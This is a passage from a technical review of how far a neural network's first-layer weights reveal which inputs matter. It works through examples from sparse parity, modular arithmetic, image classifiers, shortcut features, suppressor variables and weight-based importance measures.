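The output weights (v1, v2) are (0, 1) for AND, (1, −1) for OR and (1, −2) for XOR. All three networks have the same matrix W1^T W1 and the same first-layer biases. Weight decay would remove the unused unit from the AND network and rescale the others, so trained first layers might differ. But a reader would still need the output weights or the outputs to tell which function a network computes.

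Ten of the sixteen possible true-or-false functions of two inputs depend on both. About 4.3 billion functions of five inputs depend on all five. Knowing which inputs matter still makes the rest of the problem much easier. Five inputs have only 32 possible patterns, and it takes about 130 random examples on average to see them all, however many irrelevant inputs there are.

### Examples from a random walk

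Parity is hard to learn partly because the examples are independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, May 2026) studies examples that form a random walk. Each step picks one input at random and flips it with a fixed probability. If the label changes, the flipped input must be relevant.

Their training method lets a ReLU network use this information without an explicit search. The loss compares the change in the network's output between consecutive examples with the change in the label. The first-layer weights start at zero, and after one large batch the weight on x_j is proportional to

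Σ (change in y) × (change in x_j).

When only an irrelevant input flips, the label stays the same and the term is zero. The weights on irrelevant inputs are therefore exactly zero after one step, without weight decay or label noise. For a parity, each flip of a relevant input adds 4 or −4. These terms average to zero, but their sum over a large batch is usually not zero.

This is the clearest form of exclusion, but it can still leave the network unable to compute the target. All hidden units have the same weights, so the later layer depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. Suppose the target is the parity of three inputs and their weights are 1, 1 and 2. The inputs (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) both give a sum of 0, but their labels are −1 and 1. Both inputs produce the same hidden activations, so no choice of output weights can compute the parity, even though the columns of W1 identify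 the support perfectly.

Cornacchia and colleagues prove that such failures are unlikely with a large enough batch. In a second phase, they redraw the biases and train only the output weights. For fixed k, the total number of examples grows almost in proportion to d. The result covers any function of k inputs if each of those inputs has enough influence on the output.

The advantage of training on a random walk depends on the loss and the batch size. With large batches and an ordinary loss such as the squared error, parities provably remain hard, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk hides the order of the examples. But in experiments with 50 inputs and a parity of five of them, a four-layer network trained on one example at a time learned from the random walk with the squared error. These experiments tracked accuracy and properties of the output, so they do not show whether the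 first layer excluded the other 45 inputs.

### Modular addition and periodic weights

In addition modulo p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3. A one-hot encoding represents each number with p inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. For p = 3, the pair 1 and 2 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the correct output, 0, becomes (1, 0, 0).

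All 2p inputs matter equally, since each stands for one possible value of one of the numbers. The p inputs for each number always sum to one, so any one of them could be left out. We would therefore learn nothing about how the network adds by searching for empty columns in W1.

The pattern within each row is more informative. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that networks solve this task by placing the numbers on a circle. For p = 3, the positions are 120 degrees apart.

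| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the two numbers have angles A and B, a hidden unit with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) on each block of inputs receives cos A + cos B. With a larger p, such weights form a wave when plotted in order of the numbers they correspond to, possibly with several cycles.

If each unit squares its input, two units can produce a product, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Eight units supply the four products in

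cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The output layer uses these to compute cos(A + B − C) for each possible answer, where C is that answer's angle. This score is 1 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the other two. For 1 + 2, the angles add up to 360 degrees, so the answer is 0.

Every column of W1 in this eight-unit network has a norm of 2. The same first layer works for subtraction, because reversing the sign of the second product in each formula gives cos(A − B) and sin(A − B). The periodic weights represent numbers as points on a circle, and the output weights determine whether the network adds or subtracts them.

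### Circulant blocks

Periodic weights also leave a pattern in W1^T W1. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front:

(c0, c1, c2)
(c2, c0, c1)
(c1, c2, c0).

Each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, modulo 3. Suppose two hidden units receive cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B. The entry of W1^T W1 that links the first number a to the second number b is then cos A cos B + sin A sin B = cos(A − B), which depends only on a − b. If the second unit receives sin A − sin B instead, the entry is cos(A + B), which depends only on a + b. Mallinar and colleagues call both patterns "circulant".

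They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 squaring units on half of the 3,721 pairs for p = 61. The blocks of W1^T W1 that link the two numbers were circulant for addition and subtraction. The correlation between W1^T W1 and the square root of the AGOP was 0.955 for addition and 0.942 for subtraction.

For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of a suitable base, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so multiplying 2 by 3 means adding the exponents 1 and 3 to get 2⁴, which is 1. Sorting the rows and columns by exponent revealed the circulant blocks. A reader who didn't know how powers relate to multiplication here could easily conclude that the weights had no structure.

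The exact entries of the blocks seem to matter little. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random block-circulant matrix and trained networks on 17.5 percent of the pairs. These networks reached full test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Boix-Adsera and colleagues' two recursive methods learned different circulant matrices from the same training pairs, and both reached full test accuracy.

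The learned features are not low-rank either, although four directions, the cosine and sine of each number's angle, suffice in principle. The training objective is probably the reason. With p = 61 and one cycle around the circle, the score is 1 for the correct answer and 0.995 for its neighbours, while the labels are 1 and 0. Combining waves of all 30 frequencies makes the scores match the labels. A single layer of squaring units without biases needs at least 59 directions to fit these labels exactly. For each answer, the 61-by-61 table of labels for all pairs has a single 1 in every row and column, so its rank is 61, and terms that depend on only one of the two numbers can lower that rank by at most two.

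As with parity, the features improved before the accuracy did. In the recursive kernel method, training error was zero in every round and test error barely changed in the first eight, while the feature matrix steadily became more circulant. Recognizing this progress required knowing the final pattern.

### How much the later layers contribute

*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in July 2026, varied the widths of both hidden layers in networks trained on modular arithmetic. On multiplication, the networks with the widest first layers performed best. When 32 percent of the training labels were wrong, widening the second layer did not clearly help on addition or multiplication, and it may have increased overfitting. Pasternak concludes that the first layer is the crucial one for learning features in these tasks, but the thesis tested first-layer width only on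 multiplication.

A second experiment replaced everything after the first hidden layer with kernel regression. At the same level of label noise, this combination outperformed the full network, by as much as 30 percentage points at some stages of training, and kept improving while the full network overfitted. The first layer's features were therefore good enough for the task. But kernel regression is a powerful nonlinear predictor, and it still had to learn how to turn those features into an answer.

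The result also depends on the encoding. Pasternak represented each number by its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. With the divisors 3, 5 and 7, for example, 17 becomes 2, 2 and 3. Kernel regression on the first layer's features did worse than the full network at multiplication with this encoding.

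## Image classifiers: digits, photographs and shortcuts

Researchers know the formula behind the labels in parity and modular addition, but nobody has a formula for labelling a photograph "dog" from its pixels. There is therefore no known relevant subspace to compare with an image classifier's first layer. Instead, researchers judge pictures of the weights by eye, use another trained network as a reference, or change part of the input and see whether the prediction changes.

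### Handwritten digits

The images in MNIST have 28 by 28 pixels, so each unit in a fully connected first layer has 784 weights. Plotting each weight at its pixel's position produces a picture of the unit's weights. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, suggests that weights without visible structure may be ones the network never used.

Beneventano and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different batch sizes and reached similar test losses. They plotted a histogram of the eigenvalues of the first-layer weights and showed which areas of an average digit each network attends to. They conclude that smaller batches help the first layer learn the support and make the network's features easier to interpret.

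They illustrate this claim but give no score for interpretability, and they don't check whether changing the highlighted areas affects predictions more than changing the rest. Pictures of weights can also mislead through contrast. If a plot scales its colours to the largest weight, a border weight of 0.05 looks faint when the largest weight is 0.5 but prominent when it is 0.1. A first layer can therefore look cleaner because its relevant weights have grown, even if no irrelevant weight has shrunk.

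The corner pixels are a good test because Beneventano and colleagues describe them as zero in every image. The weights on these pixels receive no gradient from the data, so only weight decay removes them. *The Janus effects of SGD vs GD* proves this for linear regression with both full-batch and mini-batch training. If the corners look emptier after training with small batches and no weight decay, the only possible reason is contrast with larger weights elsewhere.

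Preprocessing could change this. For example, PyTorch Lightning's tutorial on initialization and optimization subtracts the average pixel value, 0.2861, from every pixel in Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. A pixel that was always zero then has the same negative value in every image, so its weights receive a gradient. Beneventano and colleagues don't say how they scaled their images, but small batches would not shrink these weights to zero in either case.

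After preprocessing, all the constant pixels share one value, c. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from any of these pixels to hidden unit i is c times the batch average of δ_i, the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's summed input. Because this is the same for every constant pixel, training changes all of a unit's weights on these pixels by the same amount, and the random differences between them stay the same.

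Suppose there are 60 constant pixels whose starting weights are drawn independently with mean zero. On average, the part that a unit's 60 weights have in common accounts for only one sixtieth of their squared size. Removing all of it in training would reduce the norm of these columns by less than 1 percent. Training may instead increase the common part, because a constant input acts as a bias term, and the networks in the paper's formulas have no bias terms.

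Weights that never change also limit what the eigenvalues can show. In a first layer with 256 units, 60 pixels that are always zero, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, the block of W1 for those pixels has 60 singular values between about 0.4 and 1.2. W1 must therefore have at least 60 singular values of 0.4 or more, however the other weights change. Without weight decay, training could not leave ten large eigenvalues and the rest near zero, even if the network's output depended on only ten directions.

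### Nine directions for ten classes

For photographs, Beneventano and colleagues trained a first layer on features from an existing network rather than on pixels. They started with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, already trained to 93.07 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They froze its convolutional layers, which turn each image into 512 numbers called features, then replaced its last layer with a head of three fully connected layers and trained the head. The head needed only nine directions among the 512 features to classify images with 92 percent accuracy, and they conclude that the target has an inherently nine-dimensional support.

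Nobody knows which features are relevant, so the paper obtained its "ground truth" by training the head with strong weight decay until it converged, checking that test accuracy did not fall. At convergence, weight decay removes from the first layer every direction that the learned function ignores. This method does not show that another head with the same accuracy would have to use the same nine directions. The paper's Gram matrix for the trained head also comes from SGD with weight decay, so it cannot show the effect of small batches alone.

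They display this matrix after multiplying it by the singular vectors of W1 itself. Any first layer of rank nine then fills nine columns and leaves the others empty, whichever nine directions it uses. The picture therefore shows how many directions the first layer uses, but not whether they are the right ones.

The number nine probably reflects the number of classes. The ResNet's original last layer computed ten scores, each a weighted sum of the 512 features, and the class with the highest score was the prediction. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change which is highest, so the prediction depends on at most nine directions. Training had already shaped the features to work with such a layer. With a hundred classes, the same reasoning would allow up to 99 directions.

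These directions are also in the space of features rather than pixels. Each feature is a nonlinear function of the image, so the same change to the pixels can affect the features differently in different photographs. The head's first layer therefore does not identify which parts of a photograph matter.

As further evidence of low dimension, Beneventano and colleagues plot how pixel values vary together across each dataset. They link ten large eigenvalues in MNIST to the ten digits, and three in CIFAR to the red, green and blue channels. But they had already averaged the three channels into grey in the images used for these plots, so colour cannot explain the three eigenvalues. The calculation also doesn't use the labels. It shows the directions in which the images differ most, and the labels could depend on quite different ones.

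### Directions that a classifier leaves unused

A method that changes the input avoids the need for a known answer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 2,048 frozen features from a ResNet-50. This larger convolutional network had learned its features from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They then tested each classifier in three steps:

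1. Choose a small set of directions in the feature space.
2. Combine two images by taking the part along these directions from image A and everything else from image B. If the prediction stays the same as for A, the chosen directions largely determine it.
3. Remove these directions from all the data and train a second network on what remains. If it is nearly as accurate, the first network left useful information unused.

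For networks with small starting weights, the first step was to choose the strongest singular directions of W1. The second was to test directly whether these directions determine the network's predictions. The experiments used ImageNet, a ten-class subset called Imagenette and a two-class version of that subset. They also used Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a digit and a photograph.

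| Dataset | Directions chosen | Predictions that changed | Accuracy of first network | Accuracy of second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6.4% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12.0% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

A few directions of W1 therefore determined most predictions. Image B had little influence. With two Imagenette classes, the combined image's prediction differed from B's in 47 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected for unrelated images. Still, exchanging everything outside the chosen directions changed the network's output scores by 16 to 39 percent, so the functions did depend on the other directions, though usually not enough to change the predicted class. These results are good evidence that the chosen directions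 align with the learned function, but not that the other directions are irrelevant to it.

The second networks were almost as accurate as the first on every dataset except Imagenette. A network can therefore make similar predictions from several different sets of directions. There is probably no single "true" support for the CIFAR-10 head to find, and a direction with a small weight in W1 may still carry information about the label.

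Training a second network of the same kind from new random weights rarely reveals what the first one missed. When two networks were trained independently on the two-class version of Imagenette, about 96 percent of the more accurate network's mistakes were also made by the other. This share fell to 79 percent when the second network was trained without the first one's directions. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that their first layers have identified everything that matters.

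Morwani and colleagues also prove, in a simple setting, that a network can ignore a useful input. Suppose x1 is positive for one class and negative for the other, with a wide enough gap, and x2 is close to 1 or −1 for the first class and close to 0 for the second. Either input alone is enough to classify every example, but x2 requires a nonlinear rule. If the inputs are independent within each class and training converges, an infinitely wide ReLU network with small starting weights ends up with first-layer weights of exactly zero on x2, so it uses only x1.

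### The same accuracy with an unreadable first layer

The scale of the starting weights changed what W1 showed. Morwani and colleagues also trained networks at roughly the scale of the Kaiming scheme, which Beneventano and colleagues used in their fifteen-input experiment. In very wide networks, this scale leads to lazy training, in which the weights hardly change.

To compare the two cases, they tracked the effective rank of W1. They divided its squared singular values by their sum to get shares p_1, p_2 and so on, and computed

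effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

If k singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is k. Many weak directions together can also raise the effective rank. It is about 20 for the first layer in the earlier example, which has one strong direction and 63 weak ones.

With small starting weights, the effective rank dropped sharply towards the end of training. With larger ones, it stayed high throughout, so the strongest directions of W1 no longer gave a useful summary, even though the networks' predictions still depended mainly on a few directions. Morwani and colleagues found these directions by keeping the trained network fixed and searching for a projection that preserved correct predictions while making the network's output on the rest of the input as close as possible to a random guess.

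On MNIST-CIFAR, exchanging everything outside two directions changed only 0.5 percent of predictions. On Imagenette, exchanging everything outside 15 directions changed 11 percent. On all five datasets, accuracy was within one percentage point of that of networks trained from small starting weights. So a network trained on real images can also depend mainly on a few directions without this being visible in its first layer, and its accuracy does not indicate whether that layer is readable.

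These experiments did not compare batch sizes. As in the CIFAR-10 head, W1 acts on features, so a direction in W1 does not correspond to a visible part of the photograph.

### A shortcut that hides the target

A first layer can also give most of its weight to an input that the target does not depend on. Such an input is a shortcut if it usually matches the label in the training data, as a water background might for waterbirds. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a case with d inputs, each 1 or −1, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label is −x1x2, the XOR of two inputs. A third input, x3, is not part of this rule but equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random.

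They trained both layers of a ReLU network with mini-batch SGD and the logistic loss. While the output is close to zero, the average update pushes a hidden unit's weight on x3 towards the sign of its output weight a, with a strength of about |a|(1/2 − λ). This push does not depend on the current size of the weight on x3, whereas the push towards XOR depends on the unit's weights on x1 and x2. With d inputs and a random start, those two weights make up about 1/√d of the length of the unit's weight vector. The push towards the shortcut, x3, is therefore initially stronger by a factor of about √d, or ten for 100 inputs.

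The information exponent is 1 for x3 and 2 for XOR. The shortcut also makes XOR slower to learn, for two reasons. First, under the logistic loss, an example has less influence once the network classifies it confidently. For an example with margin γ (the output multiplied by the correct label), this influence is 1/(1 + e^γ), which falls from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.05 at γ = 3. Most examples reach a large margin through x3 alone. Second, computing XOR requires ReLU units that switch on or off with x1 and x2, but a unit with a large weight on x3 switches with x3.

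LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the network correctly classifies nearly all the examples that follow the shortcut and misclassifies nearly all the exceptions. This holds even after enough training to learn XOR from a dataset without the shortcut. The first layer's weights in the XOR directions grow by at most a power of log d, while the weight on x3 dominates. Someone reading W1 would correctly conclude that the network relies on x3, but would be wrong about which inputs the target depends on.

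Weight decay would not correct this, because it removes only weights on inputs that the learned function ignores, and this network uses x3. Clearing weights with small batches would not correct it either, for the same reason.

With a less reliable shortcut, the network can eventually learn XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and batches of 5,000, some units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. When λ was large enough, the network classified both groups of examples correctly, but its weights on x3 never fully disappeared. Large first-layer weights on x3 therefore do not show that the network still gets the exceptions wrong.

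The delay can be long. In a simplified model of one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar start the weight on x3 at the level where it would settle without XOR, and calculate when the XOR weight overtakes it. If the XOR weight starts at w, the time is about

log(√γ*/w) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*), where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

Time again means steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w = 0.001, the formula gives the following values.

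| Exceptions to the shortcut (λ) | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

The first layer highlights the wrong input for longer when the exceptions are rarer. The evidence for this later stage comes from the simulations and the one-unit model, and the full theorem does not cover it.

### Patches and tokens

Most large image models apply the same first-layer weights, W1, to each patch of an image instead of connecting every pixel to every first-layer unit. A convolutional network uses small patches, and a vision transformer uses a grid of larger ones. If the patches do not overlap, as in a standard vision transformer, the architecture still guarantees that adding v to any patch leaves the output unchanged when W1 v = 0. Patches in a convolutional network usually overlap, so adding v to one also changes parts of its neighbours, and the output can change.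 Because the weights are shared, the first layer of either network cannot learn to give the corners less weight than the centre, and only later layers can weight locations differently.

The first layer can still show that the network ignores a pattern, such as a certain colour or fine texture, if W1 maps every patch of the pattern to zero. But here too, containment often rules out no patterns. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 values, so a layer with 64 filters can have full rank and respond to every possible pattern.

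In a transformer that processes text, the first linear map is usually the embedding, which assigns a list of numbers to each token (a word or part of a word). With one-hot inputs, each column of W1 is the embedding of one token. As with modular addition, a column of zeros does not mean that the token is irrelevant, because the network can still distinguish it from all the others. The network treats two tokens alike only if their embeddings are the same.

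Tokens that never occur in the training text are like the corner pixels in MNIST. Without weight decay, their embeddings keep their random starting values, unless the model also uses the embedding matrix to compute its output scores. In that case, the embeddings receive a gradient from the output.

No well-known experiment on convolutional networks or transformers tests whether small batches clear irrelevant directions from the first layer, though smaller experiments may exist. The closest work is by Galanti and colleagues, who studied how training settings affect the rank of weight matrices. They found that the bias toward low rank had a noticeable but marginal effect on test performance. However, low rank does not show which inputs a layer excludes. Researchers could test the claim directly by adding a label-independent pattern to random image patches, training with several batch sizes,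 and measuring how strongly W1 still responds to the pattern.

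## Correlated inputs: when a large weight marks an input that carries no signal

A shortcut helps a network predict the label although the target rule does not use it. Correlated inputs can also produce the opposite case, in which the best prediction requires an input that has no relation to the label on its own. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain research. One sensor records a signal s together with a disturbance n, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. If the target is the signal, then

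x1 = s + n, x2 = n and y = s.

Suppose y = s, x1 = s + n and x2 = n, where s and n are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. Then x1 − x2 equals y exactly, and no other linear function of the two inputs fits without error. The weights on x1 and x2 are therefore equal in size, even though x2 is independent of y. An input with almost no signal can also get the larger weight. In a second example from the same paper, the best linear classifier gives a channel that barely correlates with the class (0.04) twice as much weight as the channel that carries the signal.

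### How the weight on the disturbance grows

Beneventano and colleagues prove that training shrinks irrelevant first-layer weights when relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated. That assumption fails here because the average of x1x2 is one. For a linear model b1x1 + b2x2 trained on half the squared error, the slope of the loss in b2 is b1 + b2, so b2 stops changing only when it equals −b1. Once the model starts to use x1, training therefore pushes b2 away from zero. With full-batch training from zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights (b1, b2) are (0.1, 0) after one step and (0.18, −0.01) after two.

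Weight decay barely changes the outcome. In a linear network with one hidden layer and λ = 0.01, the penalized solution still gives x2 about 99 percent of the weight it gives x1. Small batches do not help either, because setting the column for x2 to zero would change a function that fits the data perfectly. The AGOP of x1 − x2 has the same diagonal entry for both inputs, so reading gradients instead of weights also makes x2 look as important as x1.

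### Two definitions that disagree

The average of yx^T is (1, 0) in this example. By the definition that Beneventano and colleagues use for linear networks, x1 is relevant and x2 is not. But the function depends on both inputs, and its relevant subspace is the line along (1, −1), 45 degrees from (1, 0).

Whether x2 matters depends on the question. Someone deciding which sensors to drop should keep x2, because the best linear prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, which leaves half of the target's variance unexplained. Someone looking for the source of the signal should ignore it. Someone worried that the disturbance affects the output has no reason to be, because when n rises, x1 and x2 rise equally and their difference stays the same. The output is independent of x2 on all data that the two sensors can produce. Changing x2 alone would alter the output, but this never happens in these data.

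Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting blood pressure for age. A large weight on age would then not mean that age is associated with the disease. The same applies to a protected attribute such as sex, which a model may give weight to in order to remove its influence from the other inputs.

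### Weights and patterns

Haufe and Meinecke's paper distinguishes between filters and patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the inputs. A pattern shows how strongly the signal is present in each input, so it describes the opposite direction, from the signal to the data:

x = a × signal + noise.

A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight can do both. The size of a weight therefore does not, in general, show whether its input contains the signal.

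For a linear model with weights W (one column per output), the paper derives the patterns as

A = Σx W Σŝ^(−1),

where Σx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σŝ that of the outputs. In the example, Σx has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the weights are (1, −1), and the output has a variance of one. The product is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The signal is present in x1 with a coefficient of one and absent from x2, which is correct.

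With one output, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between an input and the output, divided by the output's variance. If the weights come from least squares, this covariance equals the covariance between the input and the target. The pattern is then proportional to the average of yx^T, as in the definition by correlation, and one could compute it from the data without training a model. The pattern describes which inputs carry the signal but not how the model extracts it.

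Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements each. A signal made up 10 percent of the data and a distractor 60 percent, and the two overlapped in one corner of the channel grid. The table gives the average correlation with the true pattern for logistic regression with different penalties.

| Penalty | Weights | Corrected patterns |
|---|---|---|
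| none | 0.44 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| absolute weights | 0.65 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| squared weights | 0.76 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern, but all three models still had large weights in a corner that contained only the distractor. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have been statistically significant. The covariance between each channel and the class label did as well as the corrected patterns, as expected from the relation to least squares.

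Researchers still use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but interprets only the size of the entries because regularization and correlated sources can affect their signs.

The formula is less useful for the first layer of a network. If W1 is square and invertible, the patterns of the hidden units are the columns of its inverse, whatever the data. If the layer has more units than inputs, the covariance matrix of the hidden units has no inverse, so the formula fails. The network's output does have a pattern, but for a target such as |x1| with symmetric inputs, that pattern is zero for every input. Like the definition by correlation, it then fails to show that x1 matters. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point to two extensions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, that performed better than earlier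 methods on nonlinear benchmarks.

### Explanation methods and suppressors

Most popular explanation methods also assign importance to suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived exact formulas for a classification task with two inputs and correlated noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, counterfactual explanations and two common forms of SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. One of the SHAP variants accounts for correlations between inputs, so doing that is not enough to prevent the error.

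Tests that perturb the inputs have the same weakness. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the examples and measures how much the error grows. For x1 − x2, shuffling x2 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x1 raises it to 4. If the disturbance has a variance of 9, the errors rise to 18 and 20, so the two inputs appear almost equally important. Such a test would therefore seem to confirm that a large weight on x2 marks an important input.

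The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero included the pattern and a plot of the model's average output for each value of an input. In the sensor example, this average is zero for every value of x2, because the output is independent of x2. (Wilming and colleagues' formula for the pattern seems to omit the signal's own contribution to the covariance of the inputs, but this affects only the score of x1.)

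Whether a non-zero score is a mistake depends on what "importance" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables (2021)* distinguishes influence on the model's decision from statistical relation to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that people who use these methods to check models or make discoveries need the second, so they require a method to assign importance only to inputs associated with the target. This requirement is too strict for sparse parity, where no relevant input is associated with the label on its own. Wilming and colleagues restrict their analysis to linear data and leave interactions to future work.

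### Duplicated inputs

Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the target is y = x1. Every pair of weights that sums to one fits the data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2). The data contain only points with x1 = x2, so they do not determine how the function behaves elsewhere, and no single relevant subspace exists.

When a dataset contains two copies of an input, gradient updates change a hidden unit's weights on both by the same amount. The difference between their columns in W1 therefore keeps its starting value, as the weights on MNIST's constant pixels do. This holds at any depth and batch size. Weight decay removes the difference, making the columns equal. If there are ten copies, each then carries a tenth of the total coefficient, and a reader who ranks inputs by weight may overlook all of them.

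Strongly correlated inputs behave almost like identical ones. If two inputs of variance one have a correlation of 0.99, their variance is 1.99 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1). A linear model with one weight per input learns 199 times more slowly along (1, −1), so the starting weights can determine for a long time how the model divides weight between the two inputs.

The pattern is (1, 1) for every division that fits. It correctly shows that both copies contain the signal, but it is the same for a network that ignores one of them. The table compares three meanings of relevance for x2, with inputs distributed as in the examples.

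| Function | Relation between inputs | x2 correlates with y | Function depends on x2 | Error rises if x2 is unavailable in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | x2 is the disturbance in x1 | no | yes | yes |
| x1x2 | independent | no | yes | yes |
| x1 | x2 copies x1 | yes | no | no |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | x2 copies x1 | yes | yes | no |

### Importance scores computed from weights

Some methods combine the weights of all layers into one score per input. For a network with one hidden layer, let w_ij be the weight from input j to unit i, and v_i the unit's output weight. A measure that goes back to Garson (1991) adds up the absolute products along all paths from an input to the output:

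G_j = Σ_i |v_i| × |w_ij|.

Dividing by the total over all inputs turns the scores into shares. (Garson's original version also rescales the weights within each hidden unit.) As the tutorial *Variable importance in neural networks* notes, the result cannot show the direction of an effect. Olden's measure, which NeuralNetTools' *olden* function computes in the statistical language R, keeps the signs:

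O_j = Σ_i v_i × w_ij.

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) compared measures of variable importance on simulated data with known relationships between inputs and output. Olden's measure recovered the true ranking best and Garson's worst. One likely reason is that, in a linear network, Olden's measure, O_j, is the network's exact coefficient on input j, while Garson's counts two paths that cancel as two contributions.

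| Network | Garson's shares | Olden's scores | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, from linear units x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, independent inputs | 50%, 50% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| \|x1\|, from two ReLU units, independent symmetric inputs | 100%, 0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| x1 − x2, where x2 is the disturbance in x1 | 50%, 50% | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 3x1 − 2x2, where x2 copies x1 | 60%, 40% | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

In the second row, the two ReLU units have weights 1 and −1 on x1. Both units raise the output, but their contributions cancel in Olden's measure because it keeps the signs. Both measures assume that a weight means the same thing whatever the other inputs do, and this assumption fails in the third and fourth rows. A simulation with independent inputs would not reveal this problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, whose paper was last revised in April 2026, do not list either measure among the methods that assign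 importance to suppressors. But in a linear model, both measures reduce to the weights or their absolute values, so the same criticism applies.

### Interactions computed from weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use weights to find inputs that act jointly. A group of inputs interacts if the function is not a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. In a fully connected network, inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit. The method, neural interaction detection, gives a group I the score

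Σ_i z_i × min |w_ij|,

where the minimum runs over the inputs j in I. The factor z_i multiplies the absolute weights along all paths from unit i to the output and adds them up, as Garson's measure does. It is an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to the unit. The minimum ensures that the score is zero unless every member of the group has weight in some common unit.

The tests used ten formulas with ten inputs each and 30,000 examples per formula. In nine of the formulas, the inputs were uniform between −1 and 1. Tsang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, then ranked all pairs of inputs. They scored each ranking by the probability that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much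 slower method based on regression trees, and 0.70 to 0.76 for three other methods.

The effects of single inputs can look like interactions. Two ReLU units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) compute x1 − x2 if their output weights are 1 and −1, and |x1 − x2| if both output weights are 1. The score is 2 for both functions, although only the second has an interaction. Tsang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a small separate network for each input, which can absorb that input's individual effect. This raised the result from 0.85 to 0.996 on one formula but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, because the separate networks also absorbed most of a real interaction among three inputs.

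Correlated inputs create an ambiguity that no such change can remove. If x2 copies x1, the functions x1² and x1x2 agree on all the data, but only the second contains an interaction. On California house-price data, the method ranked the interaction between longitude and latitude highest. Adding the two strongest interactions to a model that had none closed 99 percent of the gap between that model and the full network, which shows that the interactions help prediction. But longitude and latitude are strongly correlated in California, so other functions might fit nearly as well while dividing the prediction differently between individual and joint effects.

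### Penalties on whole columns

Instead of interpreting weights after ordinary training, one can train the network to drop inputs. The group lasso adds

λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖

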